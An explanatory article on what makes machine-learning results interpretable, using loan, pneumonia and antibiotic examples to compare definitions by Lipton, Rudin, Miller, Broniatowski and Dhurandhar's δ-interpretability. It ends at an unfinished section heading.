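# What makes a machine-learning result interpretable to its user

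## Models, explanations and the people who use them

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model arrives at its results and what those results mean for the problem at hand. Machine learning is the practice of building models from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Many of these models are too large for anyone to read, and lenders, hospitals and courts use some of them in decisions about individual people. Researchers in explainable AI develop techniques to make models easier to understand, though they disagree about exactly how to define interpretability and whether "explainable" means the same thing.

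A loan application shows the parts involved. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) discusses one from public US mortgage records. A borrower in Ohio with a yearly income of $42,000 asked for a 30-year loan of $205,000 to refinance a house worth $255,000, and the lender refused.

Suppose a lender wants a computer to assess such files. The lender needs a *learning algorithm*, a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the answers they produce fit the outcomes of past applications well. The result is a trained *model*, a mathematical function that takes in a file and returns an answer. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that the literature uses "model" loosely for the algorithm, the finished function and a whole family of functions. The model's *method*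 is the general procedure by which it turns any file into an answer. Its *output* is the answer for one file, such as "deny" or a risk score. The decision comes after the output. In the mortgage workflow that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model recommends approval or denial, a loan officer reviews the recommendation and decides, and the applicant then receives the decision with some reasons.

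Cheng and colleagues gave the Ohio file to a small language model (a model that generates text) before and after training it further on mortgage records. The file was the same both times, but the extra training had changed the model's parameters, and the output went from "approve" to "deny". A *local* explanation covers a single output, such as the "deny" for this borrower, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour across all borrowers. Neither accounts for what a loan officer then does with the recommendation.

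### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any information about the model that a user receives beyond its output, and a user is anyone who has to understand or act on that output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a bank in India that must give refused applicants the main reasons in writing, even though its credit model combines several hundred decision trees.

A lender could use an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough in form that its makers expect people to read it directly. The model might be a short list of rules, including one to refuse any loan above four times the applicant's yearly income. An applicant who asked for nearly five times their income could check that refusal by hand.

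Otherwise the bank needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which is produced after training for a model that is not itself readable. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to an output. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. SHAP is a technique that produces such scores. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey in which SHAP was one of the two most common explanation techniques at UK financial firms.

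A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests one for a bank executive who wants to know whether the complex model's recommendations generally rest on sensible factors. The technique LIME fits a local surrogate. It makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's file, runs the complex model on each and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights show which figures mattered for applicants close to this one.

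Arya and colleagues propose showing a loan officer *similar cases*, which are earlier applicants who resembled the current one and got the same answer. A refused applicant may prefer a *counterfactual*, the smallest change that would have reversed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that would have been approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Some counterfactuals don't help the person who receives them. Górski contrasts being told to be 50 or younger, which an applicant can't act on, with advice to cancel some credit cards.

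A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Researchers can also look inside it for *internal features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. For example, an engineer might report that one pattern in a lender's network grows stronger whenever a file contains missed payments. Language models can also generate *their own account* of an output. For the Ohio file, the further-trained model produced a note that an income at this level could not support the debt. Such a note may be plausible, meaning people find it convincing, without matching how the model reached its output.

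The Indian bank could also have a loan officer write a one-sentence explanation after the decision. That sentence may be a sensible account of the applicant but have nothing to do with the model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

People sometimes need no explanation from a model that is usually right. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) name postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that work without one. They consider an explanation unnecessary when a bad output has no significant consequences, or when people have studied and tested the problem so well that they trust the system despite its imperfections.

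In other cases the difficulty lies in the goal. Accuracy measures success at a goal that somebody has written down, which often leaves out part of what people want. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can do the same for a consideration that was left out of the calculation. A lender may want a "fair" model, for instance, without being able to list every kind of unfairness beforehand. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Safety raises a related problem, because a complex system can fail in more situations than its makers could test. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation is one way to make such gaps visible to a person who can judge them.

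In the mortgage data, the recorded outcomes are lenders' decisions, so a model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with past lenders, whether or not they judged well. Cheng and colleagues removed ethnicity and sex from the data to conform with fair-lending law, but the description of the Ohio application still included the minority share of the population in the surrounding census tract. An accuracy score cannot show how a model uses that number. The score can also mislead as a measure of agreement. Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most readable kinds of model, matched the lender in 75% of the test cases. The detailed results show that it did so by approving almost everybody, in a dataset where lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications.

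That last example is also a reason not to expect too much from readability. Leblanc argues that people can see exactly how a readable model handles each input but cannot establish from this that its results are fair, because harmless-looking inputs can carry information about sex or ethnicity through relationships that nobody has identified. Demonstrating fairness mostly requires examining the outcomes statistically. An explanation gives people reasons to rely on a model or not to, and they still have to weigh those reasons.

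### Three levels of evaluation

An explanation meant to reveal what accuracy doesn't measure might fail to do that, so Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how researchers should test explanations. They distinguish three levels of testing by how closely each resembles real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. Loan officers might assess actual files with and without an explanation, while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by people, since these show how much a good explanation can help. These tests come closest to measuring what matters to the lender, but they take a lot of experts' time.

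*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests explanations with people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output for a new input, which tests *simulatability*. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In a harder variant, volunteers say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.

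In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, researchers measure a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of inputs a model uses or the depth of a decision tree, instead of running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once such experiments have validated the type of model in question. They also accept it when a technique is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

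Studies do not always fit one level. Cheng and colleagues had three loan professionals, each with at least fourteen years' experience, compare explanations from the original and the further-trained language model on ten files apiece. The professionals preferred the further-trained model's text in 24 of 30 comparisons. They were the right users, but they were rating messages, not deciding loans. Each message also came with a recommendation, and the original model's recommendations were wrong in more than a third of the test cases, so the professionals may have been responding to better recommendations as much as to better explanations.

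Few papers on explainable AI seem to test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128, or 0.7%, that had run such a test. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview", and a paper can contain a human study that its abstract doesn't mention. In an earlier review of 300 conference papers, which they cite, Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five included an evaluation with users.

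### Who the explanation is for

Anyone testing a system with real users must first choose which users. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They define six roles by a person's relation to the system and work through several scenarios, including a loan application.

| Role | In a loan application | What the person wants |
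|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending rules | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To know the reason, and to challenge or change the result |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | To know how their data affect outputs, and what deletion would do |
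| Examiner | Financial regulator or ombudsman | To audit the system and reconstruct past outputs |

One person can hold several roles, and a job title does not determine which. In their example, Tomsett and colleagues treat customer-facing staff as operators because senior employees have already set the rule that turns a score into a decision. The loan officer in Cheng and colleagues' workflow makes the final decision and is therefore an executor.

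An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. An experienced loan officer can judge whether a similar case is relevant, but an applicant usually cannot. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a loan refused because one person's credit score was similar to another's. That explanation might help an engineer but offers the applicant little. It may also harm the earlier borrower whose file serves as the comparison. Tomsett and colleagues note that explanations by analogy can expose personal data, and they suggest that a system's owners might withhold them from people in some roles.

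A loan applicant learns from a counterfactual what to change. This may worry the lender, since an applicant who knows what affects the score could try to improve it without becoming a safer borrower. A regulator learns very little from one applicant's counterfactual about how the bank treats applicants in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers.

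Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it is hard for a lender to reword one explanation for each audience. The training that produced the text the loan professionals preferred also made the notes to applicants harder to read, raising them from about the seventh-grade level in US schools to above the ninth. The researchers then trained a separate set of parameters for tone, which brought the notes down to about the sixth grade. They report that the recommendations stayed essentially the same, but the error rates they give imply that the version writing to applicants approves about 88% of files and the version writing to loan officers about 75%. On roughly one file in eight, then, the applicant's note would announce an approval while the officer's version recommended denial.

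Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both be executors of the same medical advice, yet they probably need different explanations of it. An auditor may want to inspect single cases as closely as an engineer does, without having an engineer's training. Needs also change as people become familiar with a model. Suresh and colleagues prefer to describe people by their formal, practical and personal knowledge of machine learning, the field the data come from or the wider social setting, and to list their goals separately. This captures knowledge that a scale from novice to expert leaves out. For example, a refused loan applicant with no training in statistics may know better than anyone at the bank why their income was low last year. The international standards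 bodies ISO and IEC have nonetheless kept to roles, and their technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, auditors and the people subject to a system's decisions.

Researchers judge explanations by comprehension, fidelity and usefulness, whoever the intended user is. Comprehension is what the user can correctly say, predict or infer about the model. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model does, whether or not the model is correct. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves, or could improve, the user's decisions.

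## Competing definitions: how an output was produced and what it means for the task

A person can fully understand how a model works and still misuse its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. Their model estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death, and it gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, asthma patients would lose the aggressive treatment that had lowered their risk.

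Suppose a doctor and a nurse both use this model. The doctor can read it, calculate any patient's score by hand and see that asthma lowers the score, and therefore sends asthma patients home. The nurse doesn't know how the model calculates the score, but knows that it predicts what happens to patients who receive the hospital's usual care, and so treats a low score for an asthma patient as a reason to continue that care. Researchers have defined interpretability in different ways, and whether the model is interpretable to the doctor or to the nurse depends on the definition.

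### Predicting an output and knowing its cause

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their own method summarises large datasets by picking out typical examples, called prototypes, and "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. Later writers have applied the definition to models in general and changed its wording. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of techniques with an application to insurance, defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. This version allows for degrees but leaves out speed. A person with a calculator and several hours could predict the output of quite a large model, but that would be too slow for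 an emergency department.

Tests of simulatability measure this ability. The doctor would do very well on such a test, but it doesn't cover what the doctor does next.

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed defining interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. This differs from predicting outputs, which people can do without knowing what causes them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people learned to predict how an AI sorted cases into two classes, helped by explanations whose correctness ranged from 55% to 100%. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 37 people named it. Even among the 51 given fully correct explanations, only 14 did. About half of the participants who had correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions named the pattern. The rest described something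 else or nothing, though some may have noticed the pattern without being able to put it into words.

It is less clear how much of the cause a person has to understand. The doctor knows that a score is low because the patient's record mentions asthma, but not that asthma lowers scores because earlier patients with asthma received intensive care. The doctor understands the cause only if knowing the first reason is enough. Miller's wider account of explanation offers some help. Leblanc reports that Miller treats an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer chooses what to say based on what they think the other person believes. A colleague who saw the doctor sending asthma patients home would therefore mention the intensive care.

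### Lipton's objection to a single definition

Lipton doubts that one definition could cover everything people mean by "interpretable". Researchers want a model to be interpretable so they can decide whether to trust it, find possible causes worth testing, judge whether it will work in new conditions, get more information for a decision, or check that it is fair. Many papers nonetheless call a model interpretable without saying in what sense, and Lipton thinks this gives their claims a "quasi-scientific character".

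Lipton sorts the proposed meanings into two groups. *Transparency* concerns how the model works, and *post-hoc* interpretability concerns what else the model can tell a person. Transparency can apply to three different things:

- **The whole model.** Lipton calls this simulatability, in a stricter sense than predicting outputs. A person must be able to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time.
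- **Its parts.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- **The training procedure.** For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton notes that deep neural networks come with no such guarantee.

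A model can be transparent in one of these ways and opaque in another. One patient's route through a very large decision tree may be short enough to follow even though nobody could take in the whole tree. The weights in a linear model can also be less meaningful than they look. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, since a long enough rule list could be harder to understand than a small neural network.

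People are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. A physician can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can trace the calculation in the physician's brain, and the reasons may not describe it. Lipton accepts that post-hoc explanations can be useful but warns that developers who tune them to satisfy users may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore say in which sense. If the claim rests on post-hoc explanations, they should also state what the explanations are for and show that the explanations serve that purpose.

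The doctor could have every kind of transparency on Lipton's list and still send the asthma patients home. Lipton uses the pneumonia case to illustrate a problem of transfer, in which using a model changes the conditions that made it accurate. Someone has to know about the hospital as well as the model to predict this. Leblanc makes a related point with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different on a graph but give almost the same straight line when fitted with a linear model, so a person who knows the line exactly still can't tell which dataset it came from.

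### Useful form and relevance to an audience

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin includes usefulness in her definition of interpretability. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes her definition, in which an interpretable model has a restricted form that either makes it "useful to someone" or builds in something experts already know about the field. One such restriction is monotonicity, which means that raising a given input can only move the output in one direction. A developer who knows that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia could forbid the model from lowering the score because a patient has asthma. The doctor would then have had no misleading pattern to act on. The restriction would probably reduce the model's measured accuracy, since asthma patients in the records did die less often.

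Rudin's definition applies to a model's form, so a model can fail to meet it before anyone tries to read the model. The definition does not specify who the "someone" is or what they need. Because it includes the word "or", a model could also qualify by obeying a constraint, even if no user could understand it. Leblanc, who draws on Rudin, defines the degree of interpretability by a given person's capacity to understand the model's decision process from the model alone. Leblanc accepts that this makes interpretability a matter of opinion, so two people can disagree about the same model.

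In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the term as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they propose three criteria. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits those relationships. *Descriptive accuracy*, a concept close to fidelity, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation has *relevancy* if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

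The first two criteria distinguish errors in how the model represents the world from errors in how the interpretation describes the model. Murdoch and colleagues point out that users often have to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, because a simple model is easier to describe correctly but may fit complicated data less well. Which kind matters more depends partly on the audience and the problem. For example, someone who audits a model for fairness may care most about descriptive accuracy.

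In the pneumonia case, the model predicted deaths well and the doctor read it correctly, so both kinds of accuracy were high. But the doctor lacked relevant knowledge, because the pattern of who had survived under past treatment did not show whom to treat first. Murdoch and colleagues' third criterion correctly accounts for this failure, though it relies on "insight", which is not much easier to define than "understanding".

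| Definition | What someone must understand | What counts as failure | The doctor | The nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The user must know what the output will be | A wrong or slow prediction | Passes | Fails |
| Miller | A person must know the cause of a decision | Not knowing the cause | Passes if "asthma" is cause enough | Fails on what caused the score |
| Lipton, transparency | A person must follow the calculation, its parts or the training | Steps or parts that nobody can follow | Passes | Fails |
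| Lipton, post-hoc | Whatever the stated objective requires | No evidence of meeting the objective | Fails if the objective is good treatment | Passes on the same objective |
| Rudin | Nobody in particular, since the test applies to the model | A form that is neither useful nor true to the domain | Finds a pattern that conflicts with medical knowledge | Finds the model useful |
| Murdoch and colleagues | A chosen audience must gain insight into a chosen problem | An inaccurate model, an inaccurate account of it, or an irrelevant one | Fails on relevancy | Has the insight, but not from the model |

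The nurse gets credit only where a definition includes some purpose that the model serves.

### Broniatowski's separation of explanation from interpretation

In NISTIR 8367, a 2021 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements. An *explanation* describes the mechanism that led to an output, and people judge it against the way engineers built the system. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any information beyond the output. An *interpretation* is what the output means for the system's purpose and for the user's goals, values and preferences, and people judge it against that purpose.

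Broniatowski's shortest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation might be that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A driver who understood the fuel problem but kept driving would be in the doctor's position, and one who went to the garage without knowing what was wrong would be in the nurse's. The mechanic needs both, because the explanation helps with the repair.

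The distinction comes from *fuzzy-trace theory*, a psychological theory of how people represent information and use it in decisions. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms at once. The *verbatim* form is the literal detail, and the *gist* is the simple meaning in context. If a weather model gives a 6.1342% chance of rain, someone planning a day at the beach may remember the number and also conclude that there is essentially no chance of rain. People prefer to decide with the least precise form that still separates their options, which is often a contrast between some and none. If every option offers some, they compare more with less, and they turn to exact figures when neither contrast separates the options.

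People need background knowledge to form a good gist, so a gist is more than a rounded number. Broniatowski imagines models that sort online behaviour into malicious and harmless, with the two classes equally common. A model with an accuracy of 52.4% is hardly better than tossing a coin. An expert would notice that a model with 26.7% is more useful, even though it looks worse, because reversing all its answers makes it right 73.3% of the time.

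A longer example concerns antibiotics. A system advises physicians whether to prescribe them for infections of the nose and throat, using logistic regression. It multiplies each symptom *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b* and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the illness is bacterial:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

For one patient the probability is 5–10%, and the system recommends no antibiotics. The explanation only lists the weights and the patient's symptoms, such as fever, cough and swollen tonsils, and shows how they produce that probability. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient, that they could have uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use promotes resistance and so may harm other people. Each point connects the probability to something the physician or the patient cares about.

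Broniatowski adds that an experienced physician might prescribe antibiotics anyway, because the patient is especially vulnerable to bacterial infection or because the physician thinks it better to be safe than sorry. The same 5–10% can therefore mean "virtually no chance" to one physician and "some chance" to another, and the percentage alone does not determine which of them is right. This is a problem for Broniatowski's advice that a system should communicate the gist of its output, because whoever writes the gist has already made part of the physician's judgement.

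The two concepts are harder to separate in a third example, where a system recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The explanation is again a set of weights and a probability that falls below a cut-off. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and is therefore a risk, from which the applicant also learns what to change. But the missing history lowered the score, so the interpretation gives the cause of the rejection as well as its meaning. On Miller's definition, knowing it would count as understanding how the output came about.

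### Tests of whether the two are separate

Broniatowski makes a claim about psychology as well as vocabulary. On this view, users form an explanation and an interpretation in parallel, as distinct mental representations, and often do not derive one from the other. Good evidence for this would be a finding that one kind of information improves people's grasp of the mechanism without affecting their grasp of the meaning, and that another kind does the opposite. No study by Broniatowski's group has yet reported both effects.

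The first test, reported in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020), was a survey of data scientists and specialists in fields such as botany and counter-terrorism who had tried prototype systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Of 86 recruits, 43 completed a trial and the survey about it. The researchers condensed the survey into 39 items and used factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rose and fell together. The four groups they found concerned discovering new things, making sense of the output, explaining how the system generated it, and using its visualisations. The second and third, which the researchers labelled interpretability and explainability, had a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

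This is weak support for the theory. Forty-three people are very few for an analysis of 39 items, and the explainability factor accounted for 5% of the variation in the answers. One item about explaining the reasoning behind predictions belonged to both factors, more strongly to interpretability. Separate groups of survey answers also may not correspond to separate mental representations.

Gleaves and colleagues also expected people to find the systems more interpretable if they had experience in data science, were good with numbers or enjoyed effortful thinking. Among the 38 people who completed a personality questionnaire, only the combination of skill with numbers and a tendency to question one's first intuition predicted interpretability. No trait predicted explainability. One might expect this difference if interpretability and explainability were distinct, but with so few people it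 could easily have arisen by chance.

*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) describes a larger, randomised experiment in which 205 online workers used Information Tracer, a tool that reports statistics on how a web link has spread across social media. Each participant judged whether one link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone received a technical tutorial on how the tool calculates its numbers, such as the "breakout" score, which counts the platforms on which a link has spread widely. Half also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which told them that a high breakout score may indicate a campaign, since more platforms mean more people to manipulate, and that most links score 1 or lower.

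The extra section helped people distinguish clearly coordinated links from uncoordinated ones. On a seven-point scale, people with only the technical tutorial rated a clearly coordinated link 1.02 points higher than an uncoordinated one, while the gap was 2.02 points for those who also had the gist section. Neither group reliably distinguished a clearly coordinated link from one with mixed signs, which fits the theory's claim that people think in terms of "some" and "none". However, the researchers classified the links using the tool's own statistics, so the experiment counted a judgement as good if it agreed with the tool.

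Much like the doctor, many people in the first group had learned how the tool produced its numbers but had no guidance on what to conclude from them. The experiment is good evidence that knowing how a tool works isn't enough to use it well. It is less informative about gist and verbatim representations, because the second group received more information as well as a simpler message.

The ratings fit less well with the idea that interpretability and explainability are separate concepts. The gist section did not make a statistically significant difference to how interpretable or explainable people found the tool. The two ratings also had a correlation of 0.74, far above the 0.33 in the earlier study and almost the same as the correlation between interpretability and discovery. People who rated the tool as more interpretable did distinguish the links better, but the researchers only looked for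 this after seeing their other results.

Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* that people's ratings of their own understanding cannot reveal a misunderstanding. They have designed a study that would also record people's decisions and how far they agree with various gist statements. Medical students and physicians would read about eight imaginary emergency patients and decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Some would see a logistic regression model and others a decision tree, with either a technical description, a gist from a computer scientist's perspective or a gist from a clinician's. A control group would see no model. The published slides give reliability figures for the rating scales and list the expected results, but a pilot study is still to come.

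One planned measure, how often people agree with a model's decisions, seems to conflict with the theory. The researchers expect agreement to rise when the model is interpretable and explainable. But they also expect the model's output to have less influence on experts, who rely on gist, and they expect people with a poorer grasp of the gist to follow it even when it is wrong. If agreement were a sign of interpretability, the doctor who followed the pneumonia model and sent asthma patients home would count as evidence that the model was interpretable.

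Quan and Chin (2026), who are outside the group, tested gist and verbatim formats in a different setting. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, people chose between two options while uncovering facts about them one at a time. A language model assistant summarised their notes, giving either the overall meaning (gist) or the details (verbatim). In two experiments with 54 people each, participants decided more accurately with the assistant than without it, especially in more uncertain environments. Gist summaries were associated with more efficient use of the evidence, while verbatim summaries encouraged people to explore further. Because the summaries restated participants' own notes, the experiments did not test whether understanding a model's mechanism is separate from understanding its output.

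### What philosophers mean by understanding

Whether a user understands a model depends on what counts as understanding. On one traditional view, a person understands something by grasping a true explanation of it, often one that identifies its causes. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue that familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to other scientific phenomena. A long and complicated explanation of a network's output is still an explanation, even if few people can follow it. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one.

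This conflicts with Broniatowski's account, in which people can form an interpretation without an explanation. For Erasmus and colleagues, the nurse has nothing to interpret because the nurse never had an explanation of the score. The doctor had a true explanation, understood it, and then made a separate mistake about the hospital. This view usefully separates mistakes about a model from mistakes about the world, but it also means that a perfect interpretation may do nothing to prevent harm.

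Speith and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing understanding in terms of abilities, partly because researchers can test these. Suppose a doctor can predict a model's scores but can't judge when they are a safe guide to treatment, while a nurse can judge this but can't predict the scores. Nobody then needs to decide which of them "really" understands the model, but somebody has to choose which abilities matter for a given purpose. A hospital that tested only prediction would certify the doctor and reject the nurse.

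Other philosophers relax the demand for truth. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can meet this demand for many machine-learning models, and that approximate models can help people understand them. Páez also thinks a purely functional approach is inadequate, so the nurse's practical knowledge would probably not be enough. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares post-hoc explanations with idealised models in science, to answer the objection that a surrogate model cannot explain a system that works differently. Physicists learn a great deal about real gases from a model in which the molecules don't attract one another, although they know real molecules do.

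Whether an idealisation helps depends on what it leaves out and what the user is trying to do. The nurse's belief that the score forecasts the results of usual care is a crude description of the model, but it contains the fact that matters for treatment. If a developer instead gave the doctor a surrogate that ignored asthma because few patients have it, the surrogate would match the original model for nearly everyone. But it would hide the one pattern that might have made the doctor ask why a lung disease was lowering the score.

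## Formal definitions relative to a particular user

"Insight" and "understanding" are hard to test, so some computer scientists have tried to define "interpretable to this user for this task" as a condition that can be calculated. One way is to measure whether the user does the task better after learning something from a model. Another is to compare the user's reasoning with the model's and check whether both lead to the same answers.

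### Improvement on a task

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, define interpretability relative to a *target model*, which is whoever or whatever receives the information. The target can be a person, or a simple model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. A *procedure* is any way of passing information to the target, for example showing an underwriter some rules drawn from a complex model. The target does the task before and after, and the procedure is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) if

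error after ≤ δ × error before

Suppose an underwriter predicts which borrowers will default and is wrong on 20% of files. After studying the procedure's rules, the underwriter is wrong on 12%. Since 12/20 = 0.6, the procedure is δ-interpretable for this underwriter on files of this kind, with δ = 0.6. A smaller δ means a larger improvement. If the error had risen to 24%, δ would be 1.2. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher and the target, here the underwriter, to a student, and they describe a teacher whose student gets worse as "interpretable but bad". Almost any procedure is therefore δ-interpretable for some δ, so the claim is informative only when δ is given.

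A second number, γ, measures robustness in the way that δ measures accuracy. Suppose the underwriter was originally wrong on 20% of ordinary files and 30% of files from a recession, a gap of 10 points. If the error rates afterwards are 12% and 20%, the gap is 8 points and γ is 8/10, or 0.8.

The target also has to stay in the same *hypothesis class*, the set of functions it could have been originally. A linear model can take on new weights or different inputs, but it must remain linear, so it cannot use information about how two inputs interact. Without this rule, a procedure could "improve" a simple model by replacing it with a complex one. The rule can be relaxed, however. In one example, researchers predicted people's healthcare costs with a linear model that used 32 broad groups of diagnoses, then added 19 more specific ones. The average error fell from 103.64% to 95.83% of the average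 cost, which gives a δ of 0.925. Dhurandhar and colleagues admit that adding inputs normally changes the class, but they allow it here because experts could still follow a model of that size, which means that the experts' judgement, rather than the formula, determined what counted as the same class.

Dhurandhar and colleagues measure performance rather than ask users what they understood because they want a definition that also works when an observer can't communicate with the target and can only see whether its performance changes. An earlier version, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), adds that an interpretation has to be relevant to the task, because otherwise anything could count as an explanation of anything else.

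One of their targets was an engineer at a semiconductor plant. The researchers had data on 8,926 wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, with thousands of measurements such as temperatures, pressures and gas flows. They built a list of at most four rules and showed it to the engineer, who found a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside it fell from 20% to 19%, and δ was 0.95.

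The figure comes from one engineer, with no comparison group. It measures the factory's output after a repair, so it doesn't show whether the engineer understood the rules well or just checked what they indicated. The value of δ also depends heavily on the starting point. The same one-point gain at a plant that already had 98% of its wafers within specification would have given a δ of 0.5, so comparing δ across different tasks makes little sense.

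In another case, the target was a model that predicted how pleasant molecules smell. Almost 50 people had rated hundreds of molecules, and the model used chemical measurements to predict whether a molecule would score above or below 50 out of 100. This model was a lasso, a linear model that drops most of its inputs, and it was wrong 32% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was wrong 24% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues then retrained the lasso, giving more weight to the examples on which the random forest was confident. The lasso's error fell to 26% with one version of this technique (δ = 0.81) and to 27% with another (δ = 0.84).

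The inputs that mattered most to the improved lasso had names like R8v+ and JGI7. Experts recognised them as descriptions of a molecule's shape and of how charge moves within it, and the finding led to further studies. A scent buyer at a perfume company would probably have learned nothing from the same list, but δ would still have been 0.81, because it does not depend on who reads the result.

δ also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the complex model. In a test with handwritten digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues used five neural networks in turn to help train a much smaller one. The most accurate, with about 1.2 million parameters, gave a δ of 0.98, while one with about 50,000 gave 0.95. The large network gave nearly every digit a very high confidence score, so its scores contained little information about which examples were hard. The gains can also be tiny, as on real applications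 for home-equity credit, where the same technique raised a decision tree's accuracy from 71.1% to 71.6%, a δ of about 0.98.

An underwriter can improve without understanding anything about a model. If the model is wrong on 12% of files and the underwriter copies its outputs, the underwriter's error falls to 12% and δ is 0.6, as before. Taking the model away before the second test would prevent copying. The comparison with a teacher suggests that Dhurandhar and colleagues have such a test in mind, but they don't require one when the target is a person. Even without access to the model, the underwriter could apply a memorised rule, such as refusing any loan above four times the applicant's income, without knowing how the model uses income. The general definition doesn't require a complex model, so a good training course on mortgages would satisfy it. A narrower version requires the information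 to come from a complex model, but the target still doesn't have to know anything about that model.

People can also understand a model and get worse at their work. The doctor who read the pneumonia model correctly and sent asthma patients home would probably have a δ below 1 if the task were to predict deaths under the hospital's usual care, and above 1 if it were to choose treatments. δ therefore measures usefulness for a chosen task rather than comprehension. It is fairly crude when the error is a plain count of mistakes, because a loan that defaults then counts the same as one wrongly refused. Measures based on expected utility avoid this problem.

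### Agreement between the user and the model

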